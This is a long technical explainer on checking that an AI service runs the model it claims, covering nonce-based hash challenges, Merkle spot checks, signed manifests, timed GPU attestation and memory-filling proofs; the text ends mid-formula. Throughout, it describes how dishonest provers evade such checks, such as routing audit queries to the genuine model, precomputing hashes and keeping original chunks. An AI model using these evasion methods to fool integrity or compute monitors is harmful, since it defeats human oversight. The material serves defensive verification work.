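# Verifying the Integrity of an AI System by Challenge, Recomputation and Comparison

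## The parties, the values and the basic exchange

Verifying the integrity of an AI system means checking that the system in operation is the one its operator claims to run. For a large language model, the claim usually concerns the weights, the billions of numbers that are set by training and largely determine how the model answers. In one family of methods, called challenge and recomputation here, a checking party sends an unpredictable request, the operator's machine returns a short value computed from the model, and the checking party computes the same value itself and compares the two. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers applied it to files on remote storage servers years before large language models existed.

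A customer who pays for access to a named model over the internet may want evidence that the answers come from that model and not a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services they call shadow APIs, which resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 under the official names without documenting where they send the customer's requests. The researchers found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with a method that identifies a model from the way it answers. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

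Zhang and colleagues caution that an unstable service can give bad answers even if no model has been substituted. When the answers resemble those of a different known model, the resemblance "supports but does not prove" that the other model is running. A pass in one measurement window also gives little information about the following week.

Tests on a model's answers can miss real substitutions and can also reject honest providers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to tell models from their quantised versions, which store the same weights with fewer bits and are cheaper to run. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. The paper also describes a provider that recognises likely audit questions and sends only those to the genuine model. *Trust from afar*, a study of such tests on the small model GPT-2, concludes that no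 statistical test can rule out this kind of switching on its own. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran six published methods against services that really did serve the model Qwen3.5-27B. Each method rejected an honest service in at least one permitted configuration, and three did so every time the provider had merely switched off the model's reasoning mode.

A value computed from the weights avoids both problems. Quantisation changes the stored bytes and so changes the value, while switching reasoning mode changes neither. But this check needs the provider's cooperation, and Lu and colleagues use tests on answers because an ordinary customer cannot count on that. A regulator, or a large customer with a contract, may be better placed to insist on it.

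### Who takes part and what they exchange

The prover is the party or machine being tested, and the verifier is the one testing it. In the example, the reseller is the prover, and the customer or the customer's auditor is the verifier. The verifier first sends a challenge, an unpredictable request that determines what the prover must compute. The prover responds with a fingerprint, a short value derived from data or from a computation.

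The verifier judges the response against a reference value, which is either the value it accepts as correct or the data from which to compute that value. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for checking remote machines, and it lets a verifier accept any member of a set or anything within a range, not just one number. Lu and colleagues say an honest provider of an AI service may serve an official low-precision release of a model. Its bytes differ from those of the full-precision release, so a verifier that accepts both needs two reference values. The verifier also needs to know where its reference values come from. If the reseller supplies them, a match shows only that the reseller's response agrees with the reseller's own reference value, so the model's developer would be a better source.

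The verifier includes a nonce, a random number used only once, in each challenge so that the prover can't reuse an old response. The *nonce* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the usual purpose as guaranteeing "live data rather than replayed data". Under that entry, a nonce in the general sense need not be unpredictable, since a timestamp or a sequence number never repeats either. An integrity check, however, needs a random nonce that is too long to guess, because a prover who knows that tomorrow's nonce will be 1,001 can compute the response today and delete the model overnight.

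Here a "fingerprint" is the output of a cryptographic hash function unless another kind is named. The word has other meanings in this field. Zhang and colleagues use it for traits in a model's answers that help to identify the model. Developers also plant ownership fingerprints by training a model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret prompt, so that they can later recognise a stolen copy. An ownership fingerprint is useful only if it survives when the thief retrains the model a little, whereas the fingerprint in an integrity check should change when a single bit changes. Watermarks, which are hidden signals in generated text, can't replace a fingerprint in an integrity check either. Cai and colleagues note that watermarks trace who owns the content, and that one provider may put the same watermark on the output of several different models.

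### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, gives 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a hundred gigabytes of weights. Inputs with the same bytes in the same order always give the same output. Different inputs can also share an output, because there are far more possible inputs than outputs, but with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two that do.

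NIST's *hash function* entry distinguishes two versions of this property. Second preimage resistance means that, given one input, nobody can find another with the same output. This stops a reseller from passing off altered weights as a model that somebody else has published. Collision resistance means that nobody can find any two different inputs with the same output, even when free to choose both. The verifier needs this stronger property when the prover also made the model, because a dishonest developer could otherwise prepare a harmless version and a harmful one with the same hash, show the first to the auditor and run the second.

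A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. This establishes who made a statement, but not whether it is true. *AEX* (2026), which describes a scheme for attaching signed statements to the responses of AI services, explicitly warns against reading those statements as evidence of exact model identity.

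A commitment is a value that binds a party to data it may have to reveal later. A plain hash is often enough, because whoever publishes it cannot later produce different data that match it. If the data are secret and easy to guess, the committing party should hash a random number along with them. Otherwise an outsider can hash one candidate after another until one matches. *AEX* has this problem with short, predictable requests, but the weights of a large model are too hard to guess this way.

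*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a setting in which the provider keeps its model's weights secret but publishes a commitment to them and sends a cryptographic proof with every answer. The customer's check succeeds exactly when some set of weights matches the commitment and produces the returned answer under the declared architecture. This ties the provider to one set of weights but does not show that they belong to the advertised model. To check that, the customer needs a reference value from another source.

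With a single hash over a whole file, checking any part of the file means hashing all of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The committing party cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This last hash, the root, commits to all the data. To show that a piece belongs to the tree, the prover sends the piece and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the hashes up the tree and checks that the result matches the root. For example, 128 GiB of weights, roughly a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, make 131,072 (2^17) pieces of 1 MiB each, so the prover needs to send only 17 neighbouring hashes with a piece, or 544 bytes with SHA-256.

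### The smallest exchange

If the verifier has its own trusted copy of the weights, the complete check takes four steps and uses a hash function H. W stands for the weights on the prover's machine, W′ for the verifier's copy, and || for joining two byte strings end to end.

1. The verifier draws a random nonce n, for instance 256 bits long, and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover computes r = H(n || W) and returns r.
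3. The verifier computes r′ = H(n || W′).
4. The verifier compares r with r′.

If W and W′ are identical byte for byte, the two values match. If they differ by even one bit, the values differ unless the prover has found a hash collision, which is infeasible. A prover without access to the weights can only guess, with a chance of about one in 2^256 of producing the correct 256-bit value. The nonce precedes the weights in the hash input so that the prover cannot do most of the hashing before the challenge arrives. The messages are small, but both sides must read the entire set of weights for every challenge.

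The exchange resembles a challenge-response login, in which the server also sends a random number and the user's device returns a value computed from that number and a secret key. The login identifies the user because only that user has the key, whereas the integrity check tests what data the responder has, and that data may not be secret. If W is a model that anyone can download, any machine with a copy can produce the correct r, including one the verifier did not intend to check. To learn which machine responded, the verifier needs something extra, such as a signature with a key that only that machine holds.

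### Why a stored hash is not enough

A fresh nonce in each challenge prevents the prover from answering with a stored or copied hash, because no earlier response contains that nonce. The exchange would be much simpler without one. The developer of a model could publish H(W), the prover could report H(W), and the verifier could compare two short strings without owning a copy of the model. People check downloaded files this way, and it works because they compute the hash on their own machines. It fails when the prover supplies the hash. H(W) never changes, so a prover can compute it once, keep the 32 bytes, delete the model and still respond correctly years later. A reseller that never had the model can copy the value from the developer's website.

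Reuse does harm only when the claim is about the present, though. *Sable* (2026) presents a system for proving that a given model produces a given output from a given prompt. When the model runs without randomness, a server may store such a proof and send it again for a repeated prompt. The paper calls this harmless, which seems right because the output remains correct. By contrast, the claim that certain weights are on a machine now can become false after it has been proved.

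Where the nonce goes also matters. Birkholz and colleagues consider a machine that signs a report about itself together with the verifier's nonce. The verifier then knows that the machine signed the report after the nonce was chosen, but the report's contents may be much older, such as measurements taken when the machine started. In H(n || W), the nonce is part of the hashed data, so the machine has to hash the weights after it receives the challenge.

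That strength also limits a verifier that holds only the published hash H(W). Such a verifier cannot compute H(n || W), because the weights cannot be recovered from their hash. It could ask for something it can compute, such as H(n || H(W)), but a prover that has kept H(W) and deleted the model can compute that too. More generally, a cheating prover can compute anything the verifier can compute from the nonce and a public hash. To recompute a value that depends on a fresh nonce and on all of the data, the verifier therefore needs the data, or at least some information about the data that the prover does not know.

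The simplest option is for the verifier to hold its own copy of the model. This is easy when the weights are public, and a client of *Sable* can then itself recompute the commitment to them. A verifier that cannot keep a copy can prepare challenges while it still has one. *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* (2012) describes this for files in cloud storage. The user computes a stock of challenges and correct responses, keeps them secret, and only then hands over the file and deletes its own copy. The stock eventually runs out, because the prover learns each response by giving it and the challenge cannot be reused.

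If the verifier has only a Merkle root, it can ask the prover to open randomly chosen pieces, and the random choice serves the same purpose as the nonce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) extends this from stored weights to a model run. The prover also commits to the intermediate values, and the verifier checks one random path through the network.

Another way is to rely on hardware. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a protected part of the processor hashes the weights at startup and signs the hash together with the verifier's nonce. If the verifier trusts the hardware, it needs only the expected hash.

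The verifier can also run the model again on the same inputs and compare outputs instead of hashes of weights. Whoever reruns the model needs its weights, which a developer may refuse to give to the verifier. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking how companies train large models, suggests using a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust. The verifier gives the cluster the hashes, the prover gives it the data, and the cluster runs the check without showing the verifier the data.

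## Fingerprinting stored weights in answer to a challenge

The four-step exchange works only if an honest prover and the verifier hash exactly the same bytes, and a model's name does not specify those bytes. A model's weights come in tensors, which are named arrays of numbers, and software can write the same tensors to disk in many ways. For example, a weight of 1.0 stored as a 32-bit number with the most significant byte first is 3F 80 00 00 in hexadecimal. Most processors today store the bytes in the opposite order, as 00 00 80 3F. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, the same weight is 3F 80, and in float16, another 16-bit format, it is 3C 00. All four encodings correctly represent 1.0, but each has a different hash.

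Converting weights from 32 bits to 16 usually rounds them, so the verifier would want the hash to change. Converting from bfloat16 to 32 bits only adds 16 zero bits to each number, so a provider that did this would still have exactly the published weights but would fail a check against the published file.

### How two honest copies come to differ

The file format also affects the hash. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), an industry paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, mentions that model hubs, the websites that distribute models, can offer one model in several formats, such as Safetensors and pickle. If a customer downloads one format and the provider runs another, their files will have different hashes even though the weights are the same.

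Suppose both sides ignore the files and hash only the tensors. They still have to agree on the order of the tensors and on where to cut them. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, a system for hashing models on graphics processors (GPUs), describe three procedures that use blocks of 8,192 bytes and a Merkle tree:

- "Coalesced" hashing joins all tensors end to end and cuts the result into blocks.
- "In-place" hashing cuts each tensor separately, allows a short block at the end of each, and puts all the block hashes into one tree.
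- "Per-layer" hashing builds a separate tree for each tensor and then combines the roots.

The three hashing methods produce different roots for identical weights in a tiny model with one tensor of 12,000 bytes and another of 6,000. Coalesced hashing produces blocks of 8,192, 8,192 and 1,616 bytes, with padding to fill the last, and the middle block contains parts of both tensors. In-place hashing produces blocks of 8,192, 3,808 and 6,000 bytes. Per-layer hashing uses the same blocks as in-place hashing but pairs their hashes differently, because the 6,000-byte tensor has its own tree.

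At least the hardware doesn't matter. Gan and Ghodsi confirmed that four different NVIDIA GPUs computed identical hashes.

The two sides therefore need a canonical encoding, a rule that turns a model into exactly one string of bytes. The simplest rule is to hash the published files as they are. An honest provider then has to keep those files, even if it converts the weights before running them. A rule for tensors is more flexible but takes more care. It could sort the tensors by name, then write each one's name, number format, shape and values, in that order. The values would use a fixed byte order, and each variable-length field would be preceded by its length.

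The hashed data has to include each matrix's shape because a matrix with two rows and three columns can contain the same six numbers, in the same sequence, as one with three rows and two columns. A hash of the values alone would then match for two models that compute different things. Gan and Ghodsi address a similar problem in another of their hash functions, which adds up the block hashes and so gives the same total in any order. They hash each block together with its position so that an attacker can't rearrange the blocks unnoticed. A careless encoding can therefore let a different model pass, and it can also cause false mismatches, where a system fails the check although nobody has tampered with it or misdescribed it.

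### Which parts the fingerprint covers

Even if the weights match perfectly, much of what determines the answers remains unchecked. For instance, the tokenizer converts text into the numbers that the model reads, so an operator who swapped its entries for "yes" and "no" would make the model read one word as the other without changing any weights. The operator may also put a system prompt, or standing instructions, before each user's request. The serving code controls how each word is picked from the model's output, and it could send some requests to a different model.

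Adapters are harder to deal with. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that a service may combine models, adapters and prompt templates dynamically. A fingerprint of the base weights stays the same whichever adapter the service adds. But an operator can merge an adapter into the base weights to save computation, which changes the fingerprint even if the operator has declared the adapter.

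A practical answer is a manifest, which lists all the parts with a hash for each. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a single manifest for all the files, because signatures on separate files can become inconsistent with each other. A manifest also lets the verifier check only the parts in use. For a challenge, the verifier can ask for a separate fingerprint of each part, each computed with the nonce. A single fingerprint of everything would take about as much work, but a mismatch would not show whether the operator had replaced the model or corrected a spelling mistake in the system prompt.

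Covering the serving code in this way shows which code is on the disk. It doesn't show that this code is running.

### Why the nonce comes before the data

Once both sides agree on W, the encoded weights, they must agree on where to put the nonce n. The exchange described earlier uses H(n || W). The opposite order, H(W || n), makes the check nearly worthless, even though it looks just as good.

SHA-256 cuts its input into blocks of 64 bytes and works through them in order, keeping a running state of 32 bytes. It starts from a fixed state, mixes in the first block to get a new state, mixes the second block into that, and so on. The state after the last block is the hash. Nothing else about the earlier blocks carries over, so a prover facing H(W || n) can cheat as follows:

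1. Before any challenge arrives, it runs SHA-256 over all the complete blocks of W.
2. It saves the 32-byte state, the leftover bytes at the end of W (at most 63) and the length of W.
3. It deletes W.
4. When n arrives, it appends n to the leftover bytes, adds the standard padding and processes the last one or two blocks.

The response is correct even though the prover has replaced 140 GB of weights with about 100 bytes. The prover can answer any number of fresh challenges this way.

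With H(n || W), the nonce is in the first block, so every later hash state depends on it and the prover needs every byte of W after the challenge arrives. The prover could still read those bytes from a slow disk or fetch them from another machine. To learn whether the weights are in the memory the model runs from, the verifier has to limit the response time.

### Checking random chunks with a Merkle tree

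A Merkle tree lets the verifier check the weights using a 32-byte root and a small sample instead of its own copy. The check has five steps.

1. The developer splits the encoded weights into chunks of 1 MiB, builds a Merkle tree over them, and publishes the root and the number of chunks.
2. The verifier draws k chunk numbers at random and sends them to the prover.
3. For each number, the prover returns the chunk and its path, which consists of the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree.
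4. The verifier recomputes the root from the chunk and its path and compares it with the published one. The chunk's number determines whether each neighbour goes on the left or the right, so the prover can't send one genuine chunk in place of another.
5. The verifier accepts the response only if all k chunks pass.

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, or about 133,500 chunks of 1 MiB. That is slightly more than 2^17 (131,072), so each path has 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. If the verifier draws 300 chunks, the prover sends about 300 MiB of weights and 173 kB of hashes. The prover can store the whole tree in less than 9 MB, so it doesn't need to hash anything again. But it also has to keep all the chunks, unless it can predict which 300 the verifier will draw.

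The verifier sees parts of the weights during these checks, which matters if the weights are secret. After about 310 checks, it would have roughly half the model.

How likely is a sample to find a change? Let p be the proportion of chunks that differ from the originals or are missing. One random draw hits such a chunk with probability p and misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

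1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table applies this to the 140 GB model. The third column gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of detection.

| What differs | Detection with 300 draws | Draws needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Every chunk | 100% | 1 |
| One of 80 equally large layers (1.25%) | 97.7% | 239 |
| 1% of chunks | 95.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% of chunks | 25.9% | 2,995 |
| One chunk | about 0.22% | about 400,000 |

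Replacing the model with a cheaper one or quantising it changes almost every chunk, so a few draws are enough to detect either. Retraining a single layer is also hard to hide. An edit inside one chunk, however, will almost certainly go undetected. The 400,000 draws in the last row are about three times the number of chunks, because independent draws often pick the same chunk again. A verifier willing to make that many draws should check every chunk instead.

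Under this formula, the chance of detection depends on how many chunks an attacker alters, not how many weights. An attacker who changes all 524,288 two-byte weights in one chunk faces a detection risk of 0.22%. Changing a single weight in every chunk would alter only about 133,500 of the 70 billion weights, but any draw would expose it. An attacker who knows about the check will therefore confine the edit to as few chunks as possible.

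Smaller chunks help a little. With the 8,192-byte blocks that Gan and Ghodsi use, the same 300 MiB of data allows 38,400 draws. A contiguous edit 1 MiB long covers 128 of these blocks, and the chance of finding it rises from 0.22% to about 25%. The paths get longer, at 25 hashes each, and add about a tenth to the data sent. Smaller blocks don't improve the chance of finding a change to one weight, because there are 128 times as many draws but also 128 times as many blocks.

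A verifier that repeated the check every day with 300 fresh draws would have a 56% chance of finding a one-chunk edit within a year. All these figures assume that the edit has overwritten the original chunk. A prover who keeps the original as well as the altered chunk can answer every challenge from the original, and would pass a full hash in the same way.

Sampling therefore suits a customer who suspects that a provider has substituted another model, but not an operator who fears that an intruder has altered a few weights. Google lists even slight changes to the weights among the threats to models on their way from developer to user, and only a hash of every byte reliably detects such changes.

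### What a full hash costs

Gan and Ghodsi measured how long it takes to hash GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.6 billion parameters that takes up 8.6 GB in their tests. On an ordinary processor (CPU), it took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, a 140 GB model would take about seven minutes. That delay may be acceptable once a month, but it is awkward every time a service starts another copy of the model.

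Part of the delay comes from the design of the hash function. SHA-256 has to finish one block before it can start on the next, so a processor with 64 cores can use only one of them for a single hash. The chunks in a Merkle tree are independent, so a GPU can hash thousands at once. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, Gan and Ghodsi's SHA-256 trees were between 1.1 and 30 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, depending on the model and how they divided it. The per-layer procedure did poorly on ResNet152, a small image model with 932 layers, because each layer needed its own tree. With SHA-3, another hash function, the GPU was up to 269 times as fast, partly because the CPU has special instructions that speed up SHA-256.

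These ratios reflect the hashing method as well as the hardware, though. The CPU hashed the model as one long sequence while the GPU hashed it as a tree, and spreading a tree hash over all the CPU's cores would narrow the gap. Memory can also be a constraint, because coalesced hashing needs room for a second copy of the model. The in-place procedure needed only 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL.

To answer a challenge with a tree hash of all the weights, the prover must put the nonce at the front of every chunk. If the nonce went only into the first chunk, the prover could delete everything except that chunk and its 18 neighbouring hashes and still compute the correct root. The verifier computes the same tree from its own copy of the weights, with the same nonce, and compares the roots.

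Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, want to move the whole check onto the GPU, both to make it faster and to fix a weakness in the usual procedure. Normally the CPU hashes the model and then sends it to the GPU to run. An attacker who can reach the GPU's memory or the connection to it can change the weights after they are checked but before they are used. Hashing the weights where the model runs would close that gap, but it also means relying on the hardware being checked.

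Spoczynski and Melara's design must handle models that don't fit on one GPU. They say high-end GPUs have 48 to 80 GB of memory, while large models exceed 100 GB. The GPU therefore loads one chunk of the model, hashes it, stores the hash, frees the memory and loads the next chunk. After the last chunk, it builds a Merkle tree from the stored hashes and compares the root with the expected value. If several GPUs share the model, each hashes its own part and they combine the results. Spoczynski and Melara wrote the code in SYCL, a standard for programs that run on different makers' GPUs, and tuned it for Intel GPUs.

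Spoczynski and Melara say that this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. That is plausible in light of Gan and Ghodsi's results, but they don't support it with timings, and the "Performance Results" section of their paper is empty. Their CPU figures are also inconsistent. They say that SHA-256 takes "several minutes" on a 100 GB model, but also that 10,000 models averaging 50 GB would take 50 to 100 hours, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

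Another claim, that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, would require the GPU to hash more than 1,000 GB a second. They give 32 GB a second as the speed of a current connection between CPU and GPU (PCIe 5.0). At that speed, moving 140 GB to the GPU takes more than four seconds, so the claim could hold only for weights already on the GPU.

The sample code in the paper doesn't fully close the gap that motivates the design. Its loading function reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it, so an attacker could swap the file in between. The function also marks the model as verified once it has computed a hash, even if the caller hasn't supplied the signers' keys and the hash hasn't been compared with anything. These look like flaws in an illustration and would be easy to fix. The protection from trusted hardware is further off, since Spoczynski and Melara list it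 as a future capability that depends on Intel's TDX Connect.

Another proposal is to save time by reusing earlier results. When a developer retrains a few layers, only those layers and the hashes above them in the tree need to be recomputed. This helps an operator check its own models, but it doesn't work for answering a challenge. A cached hash is still a stored hash, so each challenge requires the full computation.

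Developers of such a check don't have to write the hash functions themselves. Version 0.4 of cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for cryptography on GPUs, includes SHA-2 (the family to which SHA-256 belongs), SHA-3 and Merkle trees.

### Signed manifests as a source of reference values

The most developed effort to supply reference values is the model signing project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of the project's software in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the signature format as a standard.

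An OMS signature is a separate file stored beside the model. It contains a manifest, which lists the hash of each file in the bundle, and one digital signature over the whole manifest. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the user first decides whether to trust the signer, then validates the signature, hashes the files on disk and compares each hash with the manifest. If any hash doesn't match, the whole model fails the check.

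Developers can sign with their own keys or certificates. According to the software's own description, *Model Signing*, they can also use a hardware device that holds the key. Google recommends a fourth option, Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to an online account and records it in a public log. The log is especially valuable for reference values, because without it a dishonest developer could sign two manifests for the "same" model and give one to the auditor and the other to customers, and both signatures would be valid. The log makes both signatures visible, but it rules out this deception, as Google says it does, only if somebody checks it.

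The manifest contains hashes without a nonce, so the verifier uses them to authenticate a copy of the model. It downloads the files, checks them against the manifest, and then computes its expected responses from that copy. Alternatively, it builds a Merkle tree from the copy, keeps the root for spot checks and deletes the files.

The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that manifests for extremely large models could list hashes for portions of files. A verifier could then spot-check a model without downloading all of it, by hashing each chunk it receives and comparing the result with the corresponding entry. For a 140 GB model split into 1 MiB chunks, the list would take up 4.3 MB.

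Adoption has been uneven. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, tried signing models automatically at upload, which OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes as an experiment with a prototype. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced the format, its field for additional information was not yet supported. They planned to add details such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used.

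A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since a particular party signed them. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a signature doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. Kaggle's prototype signed models at upload, so it would have put a valid signature on a model that somebody had altered before then. The Coalition advises developers to sign as early as possible and again on publication.

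Developers who keep their weights secret can still publish a commitment to them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes a provider that commits publicly to its model and later opens the commitment for a regulator. If the commitment is a Merkle root, the regulator could examine all the weights once, on the provider's premises, and afterwards request random chunks and check them against the root.

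All of these reference values describe files. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model just before loading it into memory, which leaves as little time as possible for changes to the file. A change to the loaded copy would not alter the file, its hash or its signature.

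## Timed challenges to a machine's memory

A provider could run a cheaper, quantised model on its GPUs and keep the original weights on a disk in the same server. It would then return the correct hash to every challenge while serving customers with the quantised model. A verifier can detect this from the response time, because a machine takes longer to read data from a disk, or from another machine, than from the memory its processor is using.

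The verifier therefore sets a deadline. Let T be the time an honest machine needs to respond, and d the shortest extra delay that any form of cheating would cause. The verifier accepts a response only if the value is correct and it arrives within

T + m, where the margin m is smaller than d.

The margin also has to be larger than the normal variation in honest response times, or honest machines will fail. If that variation is larger than d, no deadline works. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) applies the same kind of rule to provers that claim to have set aside storage space. Its verifier accepts only if the response arrives within a time bound and all checks pass, including those on randomly chosen positions.

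Timing the hash from the previous section wouldn't work, because the prover could read the weights from disk while the processor was hashing and lose almost no time. A fast solid-state drive can read 140 GB of weights in about ten seconds, while an ordinary processor may need up to seven minutes to hash them. A timed challenge needs either a computation so light that reading memory takes most of the time, or one so demanding that the processor has no capacity left for anything else.

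### Checksums that cover their own code

Researchers first used timing to check the software on devices without security hardware, an approach called software-based attestation. SWATT, a 2004 system for small embedded devices, computes a checksum over the device's whole memory, reading the memory in pseudo-random order. Malicious code that has overwritten part of the memory must inspect every read and redirect some to a saved copy of the original contents, which takes extra time. But SWATT takes too long on machines with large memories. Pioneer, designed for the Pentium 4 processor in 2005, checks only a small program, which then sets up a protected environment for other software.

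*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), presented at a USENIX conference in 2023, applies this approach to the NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. Its verifier runs on the same machine as the GPU, inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of the main processor. The check has six steps.

1. The verifier copies a small checking program into a 512 KiB buffer in the GPU's memory and fills the rest of the buffer with pseudo-random values.
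2. It starts a clock and sends a separate random challenge for each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors, the units that do its computing.
3. Each multiprocessor uses its challenge to choose pseudo-random positions in the buffer. It reads the contents and mixes them, along with their address, into a running checksum. Because the buffer contains the checking program, the checksum covers the program's own instructions.
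4. In each round, the program also writes the current checksum into one of its own instructions, which changes what that instruction does in the next round.
5. The GPU adds up the checksums from all the multiprocessors and returns the total.
6. The verifier computes the same total from its own copy of the program, then compares the values and checks the time.

The fourth step is meant to stop an attacker from running an altered program while computing the checksum over a clean copy elsewhere in memory. The attacker would have to keep changing instructions in two places, which takes time.

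If the GPU passes, it and the verifier establish a secret key. The GPU then hashes a nonce followed by the program the customer wants to run, and the verifier compares the result with the expected hash. The checking program starts the customer's program directly, so an attacker can't substitute another program between the check and the launch. The key protects any data the customer sends afterwards, which could include a model's weights.

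The deadline works because the checksum keeps the whole GPU busy, so even one extra instruction causes a delay. In tests on an A100, 100,000 rounds took 494.1 milliseconds (ms) on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 ms. Ivanov and colleagues set the deadline 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 496.4 ms, and estimate that about one honest run in 200 would miss it and have to start again. To imitate an attack, they added one instruction that does nothing to the program's loop of 428 instructions. The average rose to 497.7 ms, and even the fastest run, at 496.6 ms, missed the deadline.

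They conclude that nobody could add an instruction without causing a detectable delay. But the margin is thin, because if the altered runs had varied as much as the honest ones, about 7% would have met the deadline. A verifier would therefore be safer requiring the machine to meet the deadline several times in a row.

More importantly, these measurements come from a version without the fourth step. When Ivanov and colleagues included the self-changing instructions, the GPU had to wait for each new version to load and reached only 75% of its peak speed. An attacker could use some of that idle time to run extra instructions, and Ivanov and colleagues report no detection margin for this version. Adding more computation to each round restored full speed, but the verifier then needed 8 to 39 minutes, depending on its processor, to recompute a checksum that took the GPU 12.4 seconds. They consider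 this impractical. SAGE has therefore not yet combined its precise timing with its defence against copied programs. Ivanov and colleagues think GPU makers could solve this by adding an instruction that clears the GPU's store of recently used instructions.

Even with the simpler version, the verifier took 102 seconds on an Intel processor and 21.6 seconds on an AMD one to recompute half a second of GPU work. The verifier chooses the challenges, so it could do this work in advance. Once the check was over, the customer's program ran at its normal speed.

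SAGE also depends on strong assumptions about the host machine. The verifier must know the GPU's exact model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed, because all of these affect T. If the machine has several GPUs, the check has to start with the fastest, so that an attacker can't use a faster GPU to cheat on a slower one's check. Ivanov and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the operating system, but they trust the SGX enclave, the GPU hardware and the driver that passes commands to the GPU. The driver runs outside the enclave, where an attacker who controls the operating system could presumably alter it. Ivanov and colleagues leave moving the driver into the enclave to future work.

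### Checking whether data is in the GPU's own memory

SAGE's checksum covers half a megabyte of code and padding. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a much larger block of data was in a GPU's own memory or in its host's main memory. They aimed to detect hidden use of a GPU without trusting either the GPU or its host.

The verifier places a block of random data in the GPU's memory. Later, at an unpredictable moment, it sends a set of nonces. The GPU must use them to compute many hashes of data from the block with Argon2id, a hash function designed to use a lot of memory. Each read depends on the result of the one before, so the GPU can't fetch the data ahead of time. The GPU combines the results into a single hash, and the verifier checks both its value and the response time.

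In tests on an NVIDIA H100 with a 60 GB block, responses took over 350 ms longer when the block was in the host's memory than when it was in the GPU's. Monfared and colleagues also ran language models on the GPU during the test. The largest, Qwen2.5-72B, did not fit in the GPU's memory alongside the block, so part of the block spilled into the host's memory and the responses slowed noticeably. A prover that wants to run such a model in secret therefore has to either leave the model short of memory or respond late.

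A pass shows only that the block was in memory at the moment of the challenge. In these tests, the verifier waited a random time of up to two minutes between challenges so that the prover couldn't safely move the block out and bring it back just before the next one. The checks used little power and barely slowed other work on the GPU, but the block took up most of its memory, which would be a problem for a GPU meant to serve a large model. A verifier with its own copy of the model's weights could in principle challenge the prover on those instead, since they have to be in memory anyway.

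The 350 ms gap makes the two cases easy to tell apart, but Monfared and colleagues do not set a formal deadline or measure how often the test would give a wrong result. They also accept that another GPU of the same model could respond in place of the one under test. They propose adding a check based on the small rounding errors typical of each GPU model, which could detect a GPU of a different model but not another unit of the same model.

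### Filling memory until nothing else fits

A machine can pass a challenge about one block of data while keeping an undeclared model in the rest of its memory. Cankaya describes a way to rule this out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on AI agreements between rival states. The machine fills all its memory with random noise, and the verifier then asks for the contents of random positions and sets a deadline for each response. Noise that takes up the machine's full capacity leaves no room for anything else, but it has to be incompressible, because otherwise the prover could store a shorter version and use the space it saved.

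The method is a form of proof of secure erasure, which Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed in 2010 for small embedded devices. Before installing new software, the verifier sends the device as much random data as it can hold, followed by a nonce. The device returns a hash that depends on both. It has to overwrite any malware to store all the data. The method works only if the verifier knows the true size of the memory and the device gets no help from another machine.

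According to *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's account of experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design, a full rack of AI servers can hold 500 TB, and sending that much noise over a typical 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours. Amodo's machines instead generate the noise themselves from a short random seed. But a dishonest prover could then keep the seed, throw away the noise and regenerate whichever piece the verifier requests.

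Amodo prevents this by making the pieces depend on one another. Each piece is a hash of its own number n and of certain earlier pieces, p₁ to pₖ:

L(n) = H(n || L(p₁) || … || L(pₖ)).

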